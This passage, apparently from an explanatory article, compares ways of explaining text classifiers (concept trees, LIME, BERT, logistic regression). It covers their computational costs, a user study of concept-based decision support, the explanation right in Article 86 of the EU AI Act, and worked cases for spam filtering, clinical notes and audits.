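| List of 20 concepts, one call each | 20 | 0 |
| Language model, explained by LIME with 1,000 copies | 1 | 1,000 |

The office needs LIME's 1,000 runs only when somebody asks for an explanation. If that happens for a share q of messages, the opaque filter needs an average of 1 + 1,000q runs per message, which equals the tree's maximum of 3 when q is 0.002. An office with 10,000 messages a month would therefore need fewer runs with the opaque filter than the tree's maximum if it explained fewer than 20 of them. The corresponding limit for the concept list is 190.

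Runs also differ in price and speed. A program can process LIME's copies in batches, often on a small model, and it can send the questions about the 20 concepts at the same time. It could also put them in a single prompt, although the answer about one concept might then influence the others. The program has to send a tree's questions one at a time because each answer determines the next question.

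Grari and colleagues measured the computation needed to run the methods on the tuberculosis task, using Gemma 3 4B on a single graphics processor. TextGrad's improved prompt needed the least, and ACT needed an amount of the same order of magnitude. DSPy took about as long as ACT but processed more text, because its prompts include worked examples.

Building the tree also takes tokens, but it only has to be built once. With GPT-4.1 Nano, a three-level tree with 10 revisions per question took 5.5 million tokens, and a four-level tree with 20 revisions took 14.4 million. DSPy took 12.2 million to build its prompt.

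### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation may be faithful and take little computation, yet still not help anyone make better decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this. In one, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people each sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species.

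Each person got no help, the model's label, the label with six concepts marked as present or absent, or the same display with concepts they could change to see a new label. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The model correctly labelled eight of the ten items each person saw. The table shows the percentage of items people got right.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
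| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 |

With emails, people did better with any kind of help than with none, but adding concepts to the label made no measurable difference overall. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. But neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label, so the experiment doesn't show that the concepts made the difference.

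The most promising result for a text classifier came from emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but could not change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). They may have noticed that the concepts didn't fit the email. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, because the experiment deliberately included many mistakes. The model got 7.7% of its full test set wrong, so a 13-point improvement on its mistakes would add one point to overall accuracy if nothing else changed.

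Bogani and colleagues conclude that people can be more accurate with concepts they can change than with a label alone. This conclusion depends on excluding the 30 of 86 people in the sparrow experiment who never changed a concept. The others were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than the label-only group (p = 0.049). But the exclusion probably left only the more engaged people in the concept group, while the label-only group kept everyone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This reply is weak because the tasks differed in other ways, including how easily people could recognise the concepts.

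People used the controls sensibly. With emails, they changed 22% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. But their judgements were no more accurate on emails where they changed something (82%) than on the others (83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts and interact with them. Few of these conditions hold when an office manager sorts familiar mail by "operational tone".

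Neither experiment included word highlights or written reasons, so they don't compare the two routes. Earlier experiments on concept explanations are weaker evidence. The two that Bogani and colleagues describe both used games, one with 15 people per group and the other with 13.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Grari and colleagues present ACT partly as an answer to regulations meant to make high-stakes decisions explainable. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for example, covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The EU changed the timetable for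 high-risk systems in 2026, so organisations need the current version of the Act to see when their duties begin.

The article doesn't prescribe a rule set, a tree or any post-hoc method. An organisation could try to meet it by either route, but a list of highlighted words would probably not be enough on its own, because it leaves out the system's role and people's part in the decision. The article would not normally cover an ordinary office spam filter.

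Readable rules make it easier for people to challenge a decision. Grari and colleagues define contestability as being able to dispute a decision by disputing the conditions it relies on. If a tree records that an applicant "has no regular income", the applicant can send a payslip, and the organisation can rerun the tree with the corrected answer. Highlights may not give the applicant a stated condition to dispute. Grari and colleagues also caution that none of this helps unless somebody has the duty and the authority to reconsider the decision.

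### Three cases

The office's choice of spam filter depends mainly on how many emails it receives, how serious mistakes are and how often the manager wants to change the rules. If the office received 10,000 emails a month like those in ACT's test set, word rules would mislabel about 300 of them, ACT about 100 and BERT about 50. ACT would need about 11,400 calls to a language model to avoid 200 of the word rules' mistakes, or 57 calls per mistake avoided.

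That may be worth it if mistakes mean lost invoices, but it makes sense to try code rules first. CLIPPER's 2.0% error on text messages suggests that good code rules can be more accurate than these word rules. The office could also let the code label the messages it handles reliably and send only the rest to a tree or a language model. If accuracy matters more than being able to edit the rules, BERT is the better choice, with LIME to explain a decision when someone occasionally complains.

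Clinical notes are a harder case because Rudin's argument is strongest there and the rules are weakest. On the mortality task, 50 rules scored 10 AUC points below BigBird, while logistic regression scored only 2.5 points below it. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, BigBird would rank about 836 correctly and the regression about 811. These figures don't measure how many patients would get different care, so a hospital should compare the two models' mistakes at the risk level where doctors would act.

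If choosing BigBird over the regression would change few decisions, the regression is preferable, because a doctor can see exactly which words raised the predicted risk. If BigBird catches many more patients who need attention, refusing to use it also does harm. The hospital could then use BigBird to choose which notes a doctor reads next, and let the doctor decide on treatment after reading them.

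The hospital should not choose between the two routes on a single score for explanation quality. Naylor and colleagues measured how much explanations changed when they altered a note slightly, so a lower score means a more stable explanation. BigBird's explanations scored 21.5 or higher, and the regression's true weights scored 1.8. But SHAP's approximation of those weights scored 0.4, better than the weights themselves, so a more stable explanation isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

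In a one-off audit, the auditor has to find out what a model that someone else has already deployed does. Training a new readable classifier can't show this, however accurate the classifier is or often it agrees with the model. The auditor therefore needs post-hoc methods, and can't inspect gradients or attention if the provider only allows queries to the model over the internet.

The amount of computation matters less in an audit because the auditor does it only once. LIME on 200 messages takes about 200,000 runs, but a narrow question can take far fewer. To find out whether a filter treats senders with foreign-sounding names differently, the auditor can take 500 messages, swap only the names and run both versions, for a total of 1,000 runs. If 40 labels change from ordinary to spam and 5 change the other way, the auditor has good evidence of a fault without having explained the rest of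 the model.
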